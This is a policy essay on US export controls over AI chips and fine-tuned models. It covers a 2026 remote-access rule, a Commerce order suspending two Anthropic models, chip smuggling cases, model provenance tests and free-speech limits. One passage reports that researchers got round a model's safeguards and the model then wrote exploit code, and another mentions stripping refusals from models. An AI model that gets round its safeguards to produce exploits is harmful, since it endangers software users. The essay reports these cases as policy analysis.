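The base model's origin does not affect whether a licence is needed, but the ownership of the company fine-tuning it does. A Malaysian company can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, fine-tune it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations on rented chips and keep the result closed without a US licence. If the company's ultimate parent is in Beijing, however, a data centre needs a licence to provide it with more than 760 H100s, even if the company, its staff and all its customers are Malaysian.

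An Indian company has the most freedom of the three, since it can import chips as well as rent them. It would need to approach BIS only if it provided computing to companies from the embargoed countries, or if the Commerce Secretary added India to the list of high-risk destinations. The US-headquarters exemption covers only the five new countries, so an American company building a data centre in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence for its chips.

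Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Brazilian company in the earlier examples could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but would have needed one to send a controlled model to its own office in Mexico. Now it needs a licence to buy the chips but can send the model without one.

### The voluntary model review

The US government reviews some models before their release through a separate, voluntary process. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for reviewing the cyber abilities of new AI models. It did not plan to publish the framework and explained it to AI companies in closed meetings, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The review reportedly covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, not open-weight models.

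Tech Brew suggests two reasons for leaving out open models. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, which limits the value of reviewing them. The administration also wants American companies to release more open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build up American open-source AI.

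The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a review could measure what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This information is most useful before the weights are released. In any case, a voluntary American review would have little influence over Chinese developers such as Z.ai.

It is unclear how the framework treats a closed model derived from an open one. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is closed and strong at programming, but the White House has not published the definition that determines whether it counts as "state-of-the-art". Either way, a fine-tuner in Malaysia or India does not have to submit its model.

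The government has also acted against individual models. Tech Brew refers to an "abrupt export control order" in June 2026 on Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's most advanced closed models. The repeal of 4E091 removed a general threshold for model weights, but it does not mean that Washington has stopped using export controls on AI models.

### Criticism and early questions

Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would close loopholes China had exploited for years. It is hard to defend banning chip sales to a Chinese company while letting it rent thousands of the same chips in a neighbouring country.

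Much of the early criticism concerned how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page text without consulting the public first, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but they already have to follow the rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen a BIS rule that the bureau had not written itself. BIS will still have to interpret the text, answer companies' questions and decide on licences.

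Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major consequences for a wide range of industries and advises companies to comment on the threshold and on the method for adding up linked data centres. An operator with several sites may have to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also calls the rule's position on the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that served Chinese companies "contestable". Given the 2009 opinion, operators could reasonably have thought their contracts were lawful.

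Another objection concerns the choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not show how much of the problem new licences would solve, compared with better enforcement of existing rules. It also asks how the government will measure success. The number of licences refused would be easy to report but would be a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies still obtain. The most useful figure would be the amount of American computing power they rent abroad, but that is also the figure that operators evading the rule have most reason to hide.

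The rule makes operators responsible for much of the checking. They have to identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports, and investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Shell companies can conceal such ownership or control even from an honest operator.

Malaysia shows how much the rule will depend on other governments. The country attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI computing may now be at risk. Lenders had become cautious even before BIS issued the rule. Bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with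 S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The rule alone cannot have stopped these deals, since suspected smuggling was already under investigation and investors were expecting new controls.

The Malaysian government's first response was cooperative. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But his ministry also asked Washington to clarify the licence requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it received official word of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

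By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had limited this cooperation, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting restrictions on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). American companies are exempt from the new chip licence for Malaysia, so his objection concerns the companies the licence affects most.

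US officials need Malaysia's help to find out what happens to chips that have already arrived there, though they can refuse new shipments without its consent. Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give Malaysian officials the customer and usage records that US officials lack, but Malaysia would have to be willing to share them. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further chip controls. The warning may persuade a government that wants American chips, but it could make Chinese suppliers more attractive to one that expects to lose access anyway.

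## Enforcing a licence requirement on downstream developers

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that export controls had never before cut off access to a running AI model. The order is the closest the United States has come to enforcing a licence requirement on a model instead of on chips, although Anthropic trains its own models and so is not a downstream developer.

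### The June 2026 order

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing the models. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the order as an "is informed" letter. BIS can use such a letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

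Commerce cited two legal provisions. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. Commerce did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Commerce did not use 4E091, which BIS had stopped enforcing although it was still in the regulations.

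Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explains that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An IP address or payment card gives some indication of a customer's location, but not of their citizenship. Even a passport check would have misclassified some users, because US permanent residents do not count as foreign under the export rules.

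On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter granting this permission. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, after a 19-day interruption.

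The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and produced code to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If so, the order denied foreign users very little that they could not get elsewhere.

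In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A large American developer has many reasons to cooperate with such requests, whether or not a court would uphold them.

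### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's legal position was weakest on whether a user who gets an answer from a model has received an export. Under the regulations, an export to a foreign national inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

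Commerce could answer that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from the finished program, but the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should change the result.

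Rozenshtein also considers the theory that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because users plainly receive the answers. But the letter named the two models rather than particular answers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January to give BIS power over remote access, also counts against Commerce.

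The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, states the government's case more sympathetically. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and an advanced AI model has both civilian and military uses. That is a good argument for controlling weights, which someone can send abroad, but a weaker argument that answering a question sends the model abroad.

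At least one customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later. Whether Commerce's theory is correct matters for fine-tuning because under 4E091 a company could sell access to a controlled model from its own servers without a licence. If the theory is correct, BIS could require a licence for that too, at least when the servers are in the United States.

### Why downloaded weights are different

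Anthropic could comply within hours because it controlled all customer access to the models. It did not have to find anyone or recover anything. It also knew about the order, had lawyers to interpret it, and had a large US business to lose.

BIS could not fully withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If it ordered an American developer to do so, the developer could delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, to do the same. Hugging Face is an American company and would probably comply. But copies would remain on foreign repositories and private machines, and nobody has a complete list of who holds them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the developer of an open model cannot monitor how people use it, because anyone can run it on their own hardware (CNAS 2024).

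Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check their customers' identities, which would end open access. Developers could run these checks before a model's first release, but the checks would be useless afterwards because any approved customer could pass the files on.

Cursor offers Composer 2.5 through its own product, so a letter to Cursor could cut off foreign users much as the letter to Anthropic did. Those users would lose the benefit of Cursor's 3 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training, but anyone who wanted to repeat that work could still get the base model, Kimi K2.5.

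### Chips diverted through Southeast Asia

A government that cannot retrieve weights can still try to control the chips used to train them. Three American prosecutions show how well sellers and buyers have hidden even large chip shipments.

Prosecutors in Florida accused four men of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, allegedly using a sham property company in Tampa as a front. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reported their arrests in November 2025. Prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

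The Houston case, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, involved a much larger order. The Wire China reported that, according to his plea agreement, a businessman named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Two Chinese companies paid his firm, Hao Global, through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere. Lenovo said the buyer had falsified its identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reported that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

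In March 2026, prosecutors brought the largest case, against three people linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. They alleged a conspiracy, beginning around October 2023, to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the three, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to a court filing reported by AsiaOne (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial to March 2027.

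The table compares these quantities with the AI Diffusion Rule's fixed limit on fine-tuning, assuming 40 percent utilisation. For the Super Micro case, the calculation uses an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, and assumes each chip is as fast as an H100.

| Case | Chips | Outcome so far | Time for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 400 A100s shipped | Four arrests | 16 years |
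| Houston | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered | Guilty plea | 3.5 months |
| Super Micro | About 62,500, if the whole $2.5 billion went on chips at the assumed price | One guilty plea, one trial due in 2027 | 12 days |

The Florida shipment was far too small for a training run at the limit, but it could have repeated AI Singapore's training of Llama in about three weeks. The Super Micro figure is larger than the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year quota of 50,000 H100s for a second-tier country, but it is the alleged total value of a conspiracy, not a count of chips found in China.

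It is encouraging that investigators in these cases eventually identified people, payments and shipments, but they did so slowly. The Super Micro scheme had allegedly run for more than two years before prosecutors charged anyone, while a fine-tuning run takes weeks or months. A conviction that comes after the training is finished can only deter other smugglers.

US policy was also changing. The Justice Department announced two further arrests in the Houston case on the day President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent share, according to *DOJ* (2025), an Axios report. The two decisions are consistent, because the sales would need approval and the smuggled chips had none. But it is harder to ask Malaysia or Thailand to help stop a trade that the US may soon permit.

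### Inspectors and location checks

BIS checks what happened to exported goods by sending officers to visit the buyer. Grunewald and Fist noted in a 2025 CNAS study of chip smuggling that BIS then had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 checks a year worldwide, across all controlled products. If the officer for Southeast Asia did nothing but visit Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects, at one a week, visiting each of them once would take more than two years.

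Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range is evidence that inspectors can see little of the smuggling.

A visit can also mislead inspectors. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man loosening serial-number labels with a hair dryer and sticking them on dummy servers. The real servers could then go to China while the dummies stayed behind for inspectors to count.

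A location check inside the chip would make it much harder to substitute a dummy. The chip uses a secret key to sign a reply to a nearby server, which measures the delay to check the chip's location, as BIS suggested for data centres in 2025. A dummy has no key, so it cannot reply. Someone could still unplug the real chip, but the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that let data-centre operators confirm which country their chips were in, but its use was optional, and smugglers would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in March 2026, proposed embedding tracking technology in exported chips, according to the newsletter AI Central. Mandatory location checks could reduce foreign sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chip, though Nvidia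 denied that the features existed. Other governments might be just as suspicious of hardware that reports to a foreign company.

Location checks would help enforce country limits on chips, including the licences that five countries now need. They would do little to enforce a limit on fine-tuning, because they cannot show what a chip is computing.

### Finding the base of a derived model

Even an inspector who knew that someone had trained a model would have to find out which model it was built from. Cursor did not at first disclose that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The connection became public because a user found an internal model label referring to Kimi in Cursor's software, and Cursor then confirmed it.

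The evidence in this case was a carelessly chosen name, followed by an admission. A developer that wanted to avoid a licence would rename the file and say nothing. Investigators would then need a technical test, and which tests they could use would depend on whether they could obtain the weights.

Comparing two models' weights is a strong test of whether one was derived from the other. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained independently have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the derived model stays visibly similar to its base. A developer can disguise this similarity by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the file but not the model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that allow for such reordering and that, on 21 open-weight models, picked out the pairs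 that shared an origin.

A regulator can usually examine only a model's answers, because the model is closed. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was derived from another by comparing how often the two chose the same next word with how often unrelated models did. Of the models the test labelled as derived, 90 to 95 percent were, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derived models. That accuracy is enough to open an inquiry but not to prove a violation.

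The test may also be less accurate for the models that matter most to a regulator. The test set contained models of up to 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Composer 2.5 also received far more additional training than an ordinary derived model, so it had more opportunity to diverge from its base. Distillation can cause false positives, because a model trained on another's answers may resemble it closely without containing any of its weights.

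None of these tests measures how many operations the developer added. Even a perfect test would have shown that Composer 2.5 came from Kimi K2.5, but not whether Cursor's share of the training was 8 percent or 85 percent. A regulator would need records from the company or whoever supplied the chips to determine that share.

There are too many derived models to check them all. Hugging Face passed two million models of all kinds in 2025, and Alibaba said that year that developers had made more than 100,000 from its Qwen family. Many derived models are compressed copies or small experiments. Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name the base model. A rule like 4E091 would not cover the models on such repositories anyway, because their developers have published them.

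It would make more sense for the government to begin with compute, because only a few companies can spend $35 million on a training run. It could then use provenance tests to check what those companies say about their base models. It would still miss a developer that trained on chips it did not know about.

### What the United States can threaten

If BIS discovered that a company in Jakarta had sent a controlled model to Brazil without a licence, the agency's legal claim would depend on how the company had made the model. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, US-designed chips in the data centre were enough to establish US jurisdiction, through the foreign direct product rule. If the company used no such chips and had no American owners or staff, and no one sent the model to or from the United States, it is difficult to find a basis for jurisdiction.

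BIS has tried to narrow this gap. In May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. But a company that has already stopped buying from American suppliers has much less to fear from this warning.

A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. American courts can impose these penalties on people within their reach, as Sun and Hsu were. An Indonesian executive who never travels to the United States is safe unless Indonesia agrees to extradition, and it would have little reason to agree if the conduct was lawful there. A fine would also be hard to collect from a company without American assets.

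It would be more effective for BIS to add the company to the Entity List, which it can do without a trial or the company's presence. Suppliers generally need a licence to provide the foreign organisations on this list with items under US export control. Listing would badly hurt a developer that needs a new generation of Nvidia chips every two years, but one that already has enough chips, or rents them from a data centre that does little to check its customers, could carry on for some time.

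Joe Khawam, a lawyer who writes on export controls, proposed Entity List designations, financial sanctions and prosecutions against Chinese companies that distil American models. A critic in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, makes the broader objection that such measures restrict a company's inputs but do not change the incentives to produce models, since Chinese cities were competing to subsidise computing. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington would almost certainly list some Chinese technology companies anyway.

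Those measures could hurt a listed company without removing its published models from circulation. If BIS listed Moonshot, an engineer in São Paulo who already had Kimi K3 could still fine-tune it.

#### The case for chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that most developers must pass through and few suppliers control. The obvious candidates are advanced chips, large cloud services and the biggest AI developers.

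The enforcement record partly supports Khawam. Anthropic obeyed a letter within hours, and few companies sell chips on the scale that a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations requires. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that China still cannot make the most advanced AI chips in the quantity or quality it needs, so it depends on foreign cloud computing. The committee says gaps in American policy and enforcement have kept the United States from taking full advantage of this weakness.

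But enforcement through chip suppliers suits a rule about large clusters much better than one about fine-tuning. Thomson Reuters needed at most 368 chips for its legal model, and removing a model's refusals takes far fewer. Smugglers have moved that many chips more than once. A licence requirement enforced this way could plausibly catch a future model like Composer 2.5, but the government would have to accept missing most other derived models.

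### Chinese chips, Chinese models and sovereignty

A foreign developer that wants to avoid American controls has to replace both the chips and the base model. The chips are harder to replace. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly 80 percent of the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, so a job for 10,000 H100s would take about 12,500 Ascends at the same utilisation. The main difficulty is buying that many, because Chinese developers want them too. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite leading Chinese AI founders who estimate that a shortage of computing power has left China about two years behind the United States.

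Developers can replace the base model by downloading another one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that chip controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong open model at a low cost. According to another Lawfare article, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. That figure overstates their share of the whole market, since most users of ChatGPT or Claude go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. It is more informative about developers who switch easily between models, who are also the people most likely to fine-tune one.

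The June order gave developers another reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models. At a CNAS event that month, Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer these models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). A bank in Jakarta that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight because of a dispute in Washington, but nobody could have switched off a model the bank had downloaded.

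This is one practical meaning of "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to develop, run and govern AI on its own terms. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes it as a once niche concern that many governments now share. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises a warning by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri that many countries would rather define sovereignty for themselves than accept Washington's version. A foreign licence for fine-tuning would be an especially unwelcome form of dependence, because a country usually fine-tunes an open model to adapt it to its own language, laws or industry.

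Depending on Chinese models also carries risks. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. It does not cover access through apps and programming interfaces or technology that is already public, and it provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, and considers what that would mean for AI sovereignty.

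A country that builds its public services on Kimi K3 can keep using K3 indefinitely but has no right to the next version. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging Chinese system in which basic models stay open, advanced ones go through a security review and the most sensitive remain in China. Developers abroad could then fine-tune only the models Beijing chose to release. Their existing models would gradually fall behind, and they might have to return to American suppliers or train their own.

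Such restrictions would help the United States enforce a licence requirement. If the best open models stopped improving, a foreign developer would need more computing to produce a dangerous model, and American controls are best suited to detecting large amounts of computing. The United States cannot count on these restrictions, however, because China had not adopted final rules when the public consultation closed on 15 November and has good commercial reasons to keep releasing models.

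### Licences and free speech

If the US government required a licence to publish weights, it would also face the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone speaks. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

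The closest precedents are court cases about encryption. In the 1990s the government required export licences for encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish source code. A federal appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

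Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because a programmer can learn how a program works by reading its code, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. A court might see weights as a machine part stored in a file. But researchers study weights to find out how models behave, and publishing them communicates a result that no written description could replace. Even if weights count as speech, a court may allow a restriction aimed at what they do rather than at any idea they express.

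If the protections do apply, the current export system probably fails to provide them. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing authority must decide quickly and justify any refusal, and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the general law on judicial review of government agencies. A statute for licensing weights would need deadlines and a route to court, which the June order lacked.

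Financial sanctions face a separate limit under the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". The lawsuit over the June order included the argument that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. The Export Control Reform Act has no such exception, although the export regulations exempt published software and technology for broadly similar reasons.

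These arguments would protect a US company that wanted to publish a derived model, and perhaps Americans who wanted to download a foreign one, but they would do little for most developers in second-tier countries. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a company in São Paulo could not use the First Amendment to challenge a licence requirement for its own weights. The constitutional objection is therefore weakest against controls on foreign fine-tuners, but the government mostly cannot reach those developers, whereas it can easily reach American publishers.
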